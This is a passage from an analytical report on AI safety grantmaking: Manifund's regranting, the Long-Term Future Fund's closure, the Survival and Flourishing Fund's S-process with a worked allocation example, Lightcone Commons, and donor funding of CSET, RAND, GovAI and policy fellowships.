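The Long-Term Future Fund did not give its managers separate budgets. According to a commenter on Manifund's launch post who had worked with the fund, managers scored proposals and the fund supported those with a high enough average. No manager could approve a grant alone, so even an unusual proposal needed more than one supporter. From 2017 the fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. The average grant was a little over $40,000, compared with about $15,000 for Manifund's regrants.

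The Long-Term Future Fund's giving fell from $5 million or $6 million a year until 2024 to a recorded $1.2 million in 2025. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He wrote that many other funders now made similar grants and that the fund's managers had other work that seemed more useful. One of the managers, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.

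Parikh also described friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Many of his favourite grants were to individuals, companies or projects close to policy, which took a lot of legal work and put the charity's reputation at risk. He ended up considering only grants that the charity could comfortably handle. He thought this limit was reasonable for the charity, but he didn't want to keep working within it.

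None of these reasons is a criticism of committees. Manifund's regrantors also depend on a charity that must approve unusual payments, and they could run into the same trouble if the programme grew much larger. Like regrantors, the fund's managers were mostly part-time, on the theory that people who do the work judge it better than full-time grantmakers do. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, takes the opposite view and is building a full-time team.

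The old fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million went to start the new fund. Parikh thought the old fund's record mainly reflected the judgment of particular people, so he did not pass on its name. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* similarly said that its evaluation of the old fund could not be relied on for the new one. By November 2026 the Transformative AI Fund had not published any grants.

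### Speed and local knowledge

Manifund says it pays out less than a week after a regrantor recommends a grant, while the Transformative AI Fund tells applicants to expect a wait of six to eight weeks. But Manifund's figure leaves out the time an applicant spends trying to interest a regrantor. Central staff can also be fast. BlueDot Impact decides on its grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average, according to Manifund. Speed was a stronger argument for regranting in 2023 than it is now.

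The case for regrantors' local knowledge is better. The Future Fund's staff wrote that they would not have known about most of the projects their regrantors found. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant so that the student could work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call, which drew over 1,700 applications.

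Yet the staff also thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, themselves. This suggests regrantors were more useful for finding projects than for backing ideas the staff would have rejected. These were early impressions, and the staff were assessing their own experiment. They had partly randomised who took part, which might have allowed a proper comparison, but FTX collapsed soon after the trial was due to end.

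Manifund's best example of a regrantor using local knowledge is probably a $7,200 grant from October 2023. Joel Becker, a regrantor, learned that Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was unsure whether to ask AI companies for help with his research. Becker paid for five weeks of Long's time so that Long did not have to spend them applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out a welfare evaluation of an Anthropic model. Large foundations rarely consider grants this small, and Longview, for example, seldom looks at anything under $200,000.

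Becker recalls in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he was the first donor to nearly all his grantees, and that most of them later received significant money from others. That is some evidence of good judgment, though his support may have attracted the later donors. He also noticed other regrantors deferring to his reasoning. Similarly, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money to Timaeus because of Hubinger's endorsement, so the four regrantors who backed the project did not all judge it independently.

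### What the Timaeus calculation assumes

Manifund argues that this one grant justified its whole programme. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early donors as if they had bought shares in a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and Manifund credits it with 20 per cent of Resolution's grant:

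20% × $160 million = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

Multiplying the regrantors' $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting had cost in total.

The 20 per cent is a guess, which Manifund presents as cautious. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Geoffrey Irving's reputation may explain much of the grant. The claim that Timaeus paid for the whole programme holds if Timaeus deserves at least 14 per cent of the credit. Most of the gain comes from the merger. If the calculation had used only the $3.5 million that Coefficient gave Timaeus in 2025, the return would have been about six times, or $840,000.

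Manifund says it also treats all donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that the organisation sells the same share of its "impact equity" each year. But the calculation leaves out how selling new shares every year would shrink the early donors' stake. If Timaeus had sold 20 per cent in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, of their original share. The regrantors' $143,000 would then be worth about $3.9 million, less than the cost of the programme. With 10 per cent sold each year, it would be worth about $5.6 million.

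Using a later grant as a price has a deeper problem. Investors who pay a high price for a company expect to get more back, and they lose money if they are wrong. Coefficient's $160 million is what it plans to spend on Resolution's work, before anyone knows how much good the work will do. A high figure shows that a large funder was impressed, but if that funder is mistaken, Manifund's return isn't real. A cheap project that solved an important problem would also score badly, because it never needed a large grant.

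The calculation is also weak evidence about regranting in particular. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023, and by the same method that money would now be worth about $24 million. Timaeus's application to the fund was already pending when the regrantors acted. Richardson thinks the later funding would probably have come anyway, although Hoogland believes the public endorsements helped him get it. Both agree that the regrant let the team start months earlier. That benefit is much smaller than a share in everything Resolution does.

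In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund listed Timaeus, a 2023 grantee, as one of six successes. It chose the six with the help of an AI model that had ranked all its regrants in hindsight. The others included Long; Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who received $25,000 and now works at the UK AI Security Institute; and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

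Manifund argues that it makes sense to look at a few large successes because they are supposed to make up for the rest of the grants. That is fair if their value is well measured, but a programme with hundreds of grants will have some impressive successes even if its regrantors choose no better than anyone else. A better test would be to score every grant from 2023 on a measure chosen in advance and compare the results with those for the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from the same year. The money for Long and for Timaeus's first six months looks well spent to me, but I would not put much weight on the 53.

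### Friends, employers and thin review

The first dispute about Manifund's programme concerned Rachel Weinberg, who had a $50,000 budget and was married to Chen. A critic objected under the launch post that she was young and had no record as a grantmaker. Weinberg agreed it looked bad and said nobody else would have hired her for the role. Chen replied that the two of them needed to make real grants to improve the site, and that they had told their main donor in advance. Other commenters thought $10,000 would have been enough for that. Weinberg was later one of the four regrantors who funded Timaeus, which counts in favour of her judgment but does not settle whether Manifund should have chosen her that way.

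Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, later directed $250,000 to a publication that his own organisation was starting. Richardson thought the grant was reasonable but a poor use of regranting, because a donor who admired the centre could have given to it directly. Hendrycks disagreed, noting that the publication was only a few weeks old. He suggested that Manifund judge him by a similar earlier grant of $190,000 for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models, which Manifund later listed among its successes.

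Smaller conflicts of interest are common because regrantors fund people they know. In 2025, three regrantors each gave $5,000 to the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress. Thomas Larsen, who works with that team, was also a regrantor at the time. Manifund encourages some grants to people the regrantor knows. It would rather Hubinger fund researchers he has mentored than MATS itself, because he knows things about them that other donors do not, but a mentor also has a reason to be generous. Sharing the decision is one way to limit the problem. When Kidd, who runs MATS, supported one project, he listed his affiliations on Manifund and funded only part of it so that others would have to agree.

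The clearest example of thin review is a $200,000 grant to Epoch AI for a new benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do. Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended it on his own, and the public proposal left out most of the details because they were confidential. Richardson worried that the benchmark might help companies build more capable models, but he could not tell from the public information whether it would. He also pointed out that Epoch already had large funders. Manifund's check would not have resolved his concerns, since it mainly covers whether a grant is legal and charitable.

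Employees of AI companies have considerable influence over the programme. Nanda and Ethan Perez, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, together directed about $560,000 in the 2025 cycle, more than a quarter of the total. Becker, who directed another $350,000, has since joined Anthropic. Manifund values such people for their technical knowledge and says it wants regrantors from competing companies. Nanda and Perez's largest grants, totalling $300,000, went to Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for superintelligent AI. I see no sign in the list of grants that either was serving an employer's interests. Bias is more likely in what they choose not to fund, since an employee may be reluctant to support a campaign against their company, and the list cannot show that.

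Manifund has conceded its reliance on personal contacts more readily than its other weaknesses. Its first regrantors were mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Weinberg said she was disappointed that so few were in Britain. One commenter argued that without people from other regions and disciplines, the programme would keep finding the same kinds of project. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor in Latin America, replied that living there had almost no effect on what he funded, and that differences in knowledge mattered more. It helps that anyone can post a proposal on the site, but a stranger still has to persuade a regrantor to read it.

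Manifund's general answer to these problems is to publish regrantors' names and reasons, which allowed outsiders to find and debate the cases involving Weinberg and Hendrycks. The Future Fund kept its list of regrantors secret, so outsiders would have had to rely on its staff to notice such cases. But Manifund's regrantors write their own explanations, and criticism usually comes after the decision. Publicity also deters some applicants. Manifund sends people with sensitive projects to other funders, and one commenter noted that a public grant is more awkward for someone with an unusual name, because anyone who searches for that name will find the grant.

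## The S-process: combining several evaluators' judgments into one allocation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allocates money through the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each of several evaluators gets a share of the money, and software works out which projects each share pays for. The method falls between Manifund's, where a single regrantor can back a project that nobody else believes in, and that of the Long-Term Future Fund, whose committee required a high average score.

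### From value curves to grants

For each application worth considering, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curves normally slope downwards, since the first $50,000 might pay a project's only researcher, while the tenth $50,000 might pay for a larger office. Funders draw similar curves for the evaluators. Tallinn, for example, might prefer to follow one evaluator's advice for the first $1 million and a second evaluator's after that. These curves determine the evaluators' budgets, so nobody has to fix the budgets in advance.

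The software then takes the evaluators in turn. At each turn, it gives a small sum from that evaluator's budget to the project that ranks highest on the evaluator's curves, given what the project has already received from everyone (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

The evaluators see the result and meet to argue about it. They pick the topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for any number of topics. Then they redraw their curves, and the software recalculates. This repeats until the last meeting. During the process, funders can change how far they defer to each evaluator. They can also adjust the amounts at the end and make grants outside the process. In that 2023 round the process recommended $223,000 for the physicist Max Tegmark's group at MIT, but Tallinn had already given the group $1 million on his own initiative.

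### A worked example

Suppose that two evaluators, A and B, have $200,000 each and spend at the same pace. Three projects have applied, and x, y and z are the amounts they have received so far, in thousands of dollars. The evaluators value the next dollar as follows:

- A values it at 10(1 − x/300) for project X and 6(1 − y/200) for project Y.
- B values it at 10(1 − y/200) for project Y and 5(1 − z/100) for project Z.

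The number in front is the value of the first dollar, and the denominator is the amount beyond which more money adds no value. A sees no value in Z, and B sees none in X.

A starts by funding X and B starts by funding Y. Once each has spent $100,000, another dollar for Y is worth 5 to B, the same as the first dollar for Z. B therefore splits its remaining $100,000 evenly between Y and Z, whose values fall at the same rate. A never funds Y, because even after A's last dollar, another dollar for X is worth 3.3 to A, while another dollar for Y, which B has already been funding, is worth only 1.5.

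An alternative is to pool the $400,000 and allocate it using the average of the two sets of curves. The first dollar is then worth 5 for X, 8 for Y and 2.5 for Z. The best allocation funds all three until the next dollar would be worth 1.6 for each.

| Project | Supported by | Taking turns | Following the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | $200,000 | $204,000 |
| Y | A and B | $150,000 | $160,000 |
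| Z | B | $50,000 | $36,000 |

Z does better when the evaluators take turns, because B can fund it whenever B prefers it to the other options, even though A is indifferent. Averaging halves the value B assigns to Z, so Z gets no money until Y has received $137,500 and X $150,000. The effect grows with the number of evaluators. If one of six evaluators values a project at 9 and the others value it at zero, its average is 1.5, and a project that all six value at 2 will beat it.

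X also has a single champion, but it gets slightly less under turn-taking than under averaging. A's whole budget already goes to X, so A cannot give more, while averaging also lets X draw on B's money.

Spending in small steps also affects the result. If A had to spend all $200,000 before B spent anything, A would put about $42,000 into Y. B could then give more to Z, and the totals would be roughly $158,000 for X, $171,000 for Y and $71,000 for Z. B gains by going last because A has already paid for part of something B wanted to fund anyway. Taking turns removes that advantage if the evaluators report their curves honestly, though B could still try to regain it by understating Y's value.

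The curves continue beyond the money available, so they also show what the evaluators would fund next. If A and B had $250,000 each, they would together give X $250,000, Y $175,000 and Z $75,000. SFF publishes lists like this for other donors, such as *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

### What a champion can get through

SFF wants this bias towards enthusiasm. It says the process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund, and that the recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion.

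The drawback is that a project can be funded because one person overrates it. Among a dozen evaluators, the one who rates a project highest is also the most likely to have overrated it. Discussion may correct the mistake, and an evaluator who wastes money on a poor project has less for good ones. But colleagues who think a grant is harmful cannot vote it down. They can only disown it publicly, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then marks the grant with an asterisk. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the Charter Cities Institute with two asterisks and a recommended grant of $119,000. The following year, a biotechnology company, Ovelle Bio, had two asterisks and a recommended grant of $667,000.

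Since 2024 SFF has also included a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves are the average of the other evaluators' curves. It accounted for 9 per cent of the money in 2024, 10 per cent in 2025 and 16 per cent in 2026.

The difference shows in grants to policy organisations. The human evaluators work in three groups. Six are on the Main Track. Three are on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and three are on the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to help people who have little power. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks each grant down by track. Five of them, in thousands of dollars, were:

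| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 958 | 584 | 0 | 93 | 1,635 |
| RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | 274 | 749 | 0 | 0 | 1,022 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 402 | 355 | 0 | 21 | 777 |
| GovAI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 34 | 538 | 0 | 0 | 572 |

The three Freedom Track evaluators gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, 94 per cent of its grant. It got nothing from the simulated average, either because the other evaluators rated it too low or because the Freedom Track had already given it as much as the average curve would justify. By contrast, none of the six Main Track evaluators gave GovAI anything, but more than half of its total came from the average, presumably because several evaluators thought well of it without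 putting it first.

The AI Policy Institute is best known for polling Americans about AI, the RAND centre does research for policymakers, and the Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning think tank. So the evaluators support different kinds of policy work. The five grants total $4.8 million, or 14 per cent of the round. AI work of all kinds received about $29 million of the $34.3 million, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

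More than a quarter of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the organisation raises money from other donors. GovAI's pledge was $696,000 of its $756,000. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted a pledge, since their grant would also bring in outside money. SFF hopes that pledges will make grantees less dependent on it, but an organisation that is bad at fundraising could receive much less than the published figure.

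### The main round of 2026

Applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and SFF published the results on 30 September. After some revisions, it recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations, much more than it had told applicants to expect.

| Source of the recommendation | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10m–$20m | $13.49m |
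| Freedom Track | $2m–$4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | $2m–$4m | $8.02m |
| Simulated average | none given | $10.40m |
| **Total** | **$14m–$28m** | **$63.13m** |

Moskovitz's contribution explains the growth since 2025, because Tallinn's $34.10 million was almost the same as the year before. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had already joined Tallinn as a funder in the second round of 2023, although Manifund calls this the first SFF round with more than one funder. The institute funded about $1.5 million of the recommendations in that 2023 round, half of it for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank.

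Tallinn's money alone would have exceeded the top estimate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that SFF has distributed more than it estimated in most rounds since 2022. In the first half of 2023, for example, it estimated $10 million and distributed $21 million. The published range looks more like a cautious minimum than a forecast, so an organisation that doesn't apply because the pot seems small may be making a mistake.

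The Freedom Track's half of the 2026 money mostly reflects how far the two funders chose to defer to its evaluators, rather than how much went to projects about freedom. Evaluators can fund applications from any track. In 2025, the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, while applications that targeted freedom alone received $1.11 million. If the track again had three evaluators in 2026, as planned, they directed an average of more than $10 million each, over 20 times the budget of a typical SFF speculator.

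### Grants that the evaluators recommended and SFF refused

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the rounds and arranges the grants. In 2026 it declined to arrange some grants that evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, conceded in September that SFC's handling of the round had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC said it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

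SFC argues in its defence that it shares responsibility for the grants it arranges and is free to refuse them. This argument has some force, because an evaluator can decline to support a harmful project but cannot take away the money that a colleague gives it. If SFC could not refuse, only the funders could stop the grant.

The evaluators who objected also had reason to. SFF had promised them "a lot of freedom and autonomy" and designed the algorithm so that one enthusiast would be enough. If SFC can refuse a project at the end, every project also needs SFC's approval. The rule about violence is fairly easy to apply, but "inflame and coarsen" could also cover a harsh but legitimate campaign against an AI company. A funder can still pay a rejected applicant directly, though the applicant then depends on the funder to make that extra effort.

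According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), nine organisations agreed to advise SFC, which asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. They could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. SFC at first told speculators and evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. It later corrected this, saying that the panel's opinions had never been binding and that Ashkie took responsibility for the confusion. The opinions still mattered, because SFC used them in deciding which grants to refuse.

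SFC says it especially wants advice from organisations that work in the same area as the applicant. These organisations know the most about the likely effects, but they may be competing with the applicant for money. Four members have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFF recommended grants totalling $2.0 million to three of them in 2025. SFC usually shares the number of positive and negative opinions with evaluators and speculators, but only its staff and the funders learn who gave which. This confidentiality helps members speak frankly, but an evaluator who wants to defend an applicant cannot tell whether the criticism came from a rival.

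The third dispute was about the grant that SFF withdrew in October because of public statements by John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment. SFF withdrew it three days after announcing the results, calling the statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant.

SFF said it objected to Wentworth's statements, not his research, for which it had recommended $258,000 the year before. Donors are entitled to choose whom they support, and SFF warns that its recommendations may change. But a grantee who hires someone because of a published recommendation is taking a risk, and that risk is hard to guard against when the funder has a rule about opinions that it hasn't explained.

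### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, whose team helped build SFF's software, launched a rival version of the process in July 2026. He promised in the announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), that no funder or evaluator would be able to block another's grant. His organisation can still refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can send the money another way.

The algorithm is essentially SFF's, but any number of funders can take part. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can rank projects too, or rank evaluators and follow their lists. When several funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller pays $25,000.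 The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone.

At the end of a round, the funders see their final list of grants and must all approve it. If one funder changes an amount, the others can respond. Once they lock in their decisions, they have two months to pay, and Habryka will bar anyone who doesn't from future rounds. Grantees can therefore be more confident of getting the money than they could with an SFF recommendation, at least if the funder wants to take part again.

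Habryka also dropped several of SFF's requirements. Applicants do not need an advance grant to compete on equal terms, there are no tracks, and matching pledges get no special treatment. Evaluators need not attend meetings or look at every application, whereas SFF expects them to at least skim everything in the round. Habryka would rather they kept to subjects they understand. That should improve the average evaluation, but evaluators may all regard an unusual project as outside their subject. A screening team reads every application first, which reduces this risk a little.

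Funders pay a fee of 5 per cent on top of their grants, with reductions for very large donors. The platform receives 3 per cent of the grant amount, and the evaluators whose advice the funders follow receive 2 per cent. If funders paid the full rate on $45 million in grants, the fifteen evaluators confirmed by November would share $900,000, an average of $60,000 each. Habryka estimates that a new evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 hours for each later round, so the pay could be generous. Because evaluators are paid only when funders follow their advice, a persuasive evaluator may earn more than an accurate one, even though funders can read the evaluations and watch recorded debates before choosing whom to follow.

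An SFF round takes six to eight months. Lightcone Commons first planned a round every three months and now aims for one a month. In September Habryka hoped to reach that pace in early 2027 and to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. For projects that cannot wait, funders can give "direct grantors" a budget they can spend immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. If the project wins nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller unless a funder chooses to make up some of the loss. Like SFF's speculators, direct grantors therefore do best by backing projects that the evaluators will like.

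At launch, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million if others matched it, and the offers totaled about $24 million, including his. By November the expected total was about $45 million, so the additional $21 million or so must have come from larger gifts or from funders who joined later.

The funders made their decisions that autumn, and by mid-November *The commons without the tragedy*, the Lightcone Commons home page, reported the results. One recipient, Chen's earlier company Manifold Markets, announced a grant of $275,000. A second round was due to close in mid-December.

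The platform gives applicants another chance, but some of its funders and evaluators are the same as SFF's. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both programmes, and three of the fifteen evaluators (Scott Alexander, Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz) had also judged SFF applications in 2024 or 2025. The other twelve may well judge applications differently, and any funder who joins can bring their own evaluator.

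## Grants that build think tanks, university programmes and training courses

In 2019 Open Philanthropy made its best-known policy grant, giving Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the think tank CSET. Open Philanthropy said CSET's goals included preparing staff and students "for key roles within the policy community".

A grant like this supplies policy staff indirectly. It pays for someone to spend months on a question that few others in Washington have time for. In 2025, for example, CSET analysts went through nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contracts to find out which companies supply the army with AI. The Wall Street Journal ran the findings as an exclusive, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at a conference based partly on the report, according to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). An analyst who works on such a report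 gains a publication, contacts in Congress and a well-known university on their CV. An office that needs an adviser on Chinese technology will probably find that analyst sooner than an equally able engineer outside policy circles.

How much the donor controls depends on the kind of grant. General support lets the recipient decide how to spend the money, while a project grant pays for an agreed piece of work. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists both kinds from Coefficient, including $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 and a $2.74 million project grant that March for a public tracker of data centres. Even with general support, Coefficient chose the recipient and the amount, and it can decide whether to renew. The $22.7 million is a third of the $68 million that Coefficient's staff recommended over three years, so it is probably the first of three instalments.

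General support is usually better for careers because an analyst can follow one subject for years and the employer can keep paying someone whose last project has ended. CSET's second director, Dewey Murdick, praised Open Philanthropy's money for freeing researchers from short-term deliverables.

### CSET after its founding grant

Open Philanthropy based its case for CSET largely on Jason Matheny, who had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He had also worked in global health and co-founded a charity that promotes meat grown without animals. Open Philanthropy thought he combined government experience with an unusual concern about the risks of new technology. His founding team included former officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy.

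Open Philanthropy published its doubts along with the grant. It thought CSET might be premature, since nobody yet understood the risks of advanced AI well enough to give useful advice. It also worried that CSET would draw attention to AI and so encourage harmful early regulation. If Matheny left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $42 million in 2021, even though Matheny, the centre's first director, had left for the White House. This brought CSET's total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. By the time of the grant, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Former employees were working at the National Security Council and in Congress, and some current staff were on fellowships in government. This record presumably made Matheny less important to the centre.

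Open Philanthropy's two grants to CSET total $97 million, or about $14 million a year over seven years. It is the only donor listed in CSET's *Funding Policy* as giving $10 million or more, but CSET does not list it among the donors who gave in 2025. Two donors, Craig Falls and Google.org, gave at least $1 million each that year, and four gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Based on the minimum for each band, gifts in 2025 came to at least $2.4 million, though the true total could be several times higher. CSET's main founding donor is therefore no longer an obvious source of new money, but CSET is not necessarily short of funds, since it may also have been spending money from earlier grants.

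The change was partly deliberate. In CSET's *2023 Annual Report*, Murdick, the centre's head, announced that it would diversify its funding in 2024. He also warned that policy discussion "can drift toward groupthink" on computing power and AI governance, two subjects on which Open Philanthropy had funded many other people. He named nobody, but the remark was pointed because Open Philanthropy had also provided most of CSET's funding.

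CSET's new donors create difficulties of their own because they include Google.org, Apple, Microsoft, Scale AI and Nvidia, which compete in the industry it studies. CSET's work on chip exports bears directly on Nvidia's sales, though Nvidia has contributed less than $15,000. CSET says its research topics come from policymakers' questions and its own staff, and that it provides analysis without advocating policies. Staff must declare outside interests in an internal register, which managers review twice a year, and may have to withdraw from a project.

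### RAND and its president's discretionary money

RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s, needed money to study AI without waiting for a government client to ask. After Matheny became its president in 2022, Open Philanthropy made a series of gifts for him to spend at his discretion.

Matheny used an initial $5.5 million to launch a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 he received another $10.5 million, which he divided among those two, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Good Ventures lists $2.5 million for training and research (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*), the same amount a year later (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*), and $6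 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center in August 2024 (*RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*). These five grants total $27 million, and there was at least one more, in July 2024.

Letting RAND's president decide how to spend the money keeps Open Philanthropy out of the choice of research topics. But Open Philanthropy had already backed Matheny once and knew his priorities well, so it had less need to attach conditions. A successor with different interests could spend a similar gift differently.

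RAND as a whole could manage without this money. About 71 per cent of its $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 financial year came from US federal agencies, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. Its AI work relies more on donors. The Technology and Security Policy Center and a sister centre on biological threats have since become the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which studies how to protect advanced models from theft, how much computing power they need and whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. RAND says that donors support much of this research and that its own staff initiate it.

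RAND also says that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Donors can still influence what RAND studies. Its funding page lists Longview and Coefficient under unrestricted gifts and Jaan Tallinn under directed gifts. Tallinn's 2025 grant to the Technology and Security Policy Center, made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had a matching condition on only $22,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

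RAND's list includes the National Philanthropic Trust "as recommended by Coefficient Giving", so Coefficient sends some grants through the trust. The trust is also one of Horizon's largest listed donors. Because it serves many clients, this does not prove that Coefficient recommended the Horizon grants, but it makes that more plausible.

The training programme is probably the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. Fellows do research with a RAND mentor, typically for six months, with renewals for up to three years. Applicants range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, according to the listing *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*. Three years of paid research is closer to a junior job than to a course, and it gives fellows RAND experience, which counts for a lot in the Pentagon.

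### GovAI

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI at Yale in 2016, when few academics were studying AI policy. It published its first research agenda in 2018. GovAI later operated under a fiscal sponsor, the charity Effective Ventures, and is now an independent US charity with a British subsidiary. Its researchers have published in *Science* and at leading AI conferences, but training has become as important as research. In 2025 it hosted its largest group of year-long visitors, relaunched a course on US AI policy and tried out a London office for people in the field, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*.

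GovAI relied on Open Philanthropy at least as heavily as CSET did. While Effective Ventures still sponsored GovAI, GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had supplied most of its money. The other main institutional donors were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Waking Up Foundation and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic).

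GovAI accepted nothing from for-profit organisations, and no donation that it thought might compromise its independence. Dafoe was by then working at DeepMind and chaired GovAI's advisory board. Under GovAI's rules, anyone with a moderate conflict of interest could not take part in a decision, and anyone with a strong one could not give an opinion on it either.

Refusing company money protects GovAI from corporate pressure but leaves it with fewer alternatives to Coefficient. CSET's choice gives it more alternatives but exposes it to that pressure. Neither policy removes the risk of funder influence, so readers of either institution's reports still need to know who funds it.

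The three institutions also share people. According to GovAI, its board in 2024 included Toner of CSET and Tasha McCauley of RAND. Toner had been a GovAI affiliate between leaving Open Philanthropy and joining CSET, where she became interim executive director in September 2025. These connections help young researchers, because a supervisor at one institution can vouch for them at the next. But a congressional aide who consults all three could mistake their agreement for three separate opinions.

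### University research through a government fund

Donors can also build expertise by paying academics who stay in their universities. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project does this for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and it has since grown to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

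The money comes from several governments, from private donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and from AI companies. OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed them on criteria including relevance, feasibility and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. It helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 won grants. One grant funds economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, to apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems. Another supports LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is trying to build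 a system that assesses evidence without pursuing goals of its own.

The arrangement saves private donors work, since a fund with as few staff as the Tactical Opportunities Fund could not review 800 academic proposals. But it also means donors let a government institute decide what good research looks like. The institute does not describe any role for donors in choosing projects. This matters most when the donors are AI companies, because the institute also tests their models. Under this procedure, OpenAI cannot pick a convenient research topic, though it could decline to contribute to the next round.

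### Training for people who want to enter the field

Institutions such as CSET mostly hire people who already have some relevant experience, which training fellowships provide. GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) run three-month fellowships that are normally full-time. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, runs a part-time one.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Cohort | Main steps in selection |
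|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months | $21,000 | 16 featured in summer 2026 | Reasoning test, paid work test, interview, references |
| GovAI, London | 3 months | £12,000 | not given | not given |
| IAPS | 3 months | $18,000 or $24,000 | Up to 45 in spring 2027 | Written task, recorded interview, live interview |
| Federation of American Scientists | 5 months, about 5 hours a week | $5,000 | 6 in 2025 | Overall assessment, including a concrete policy proposal |

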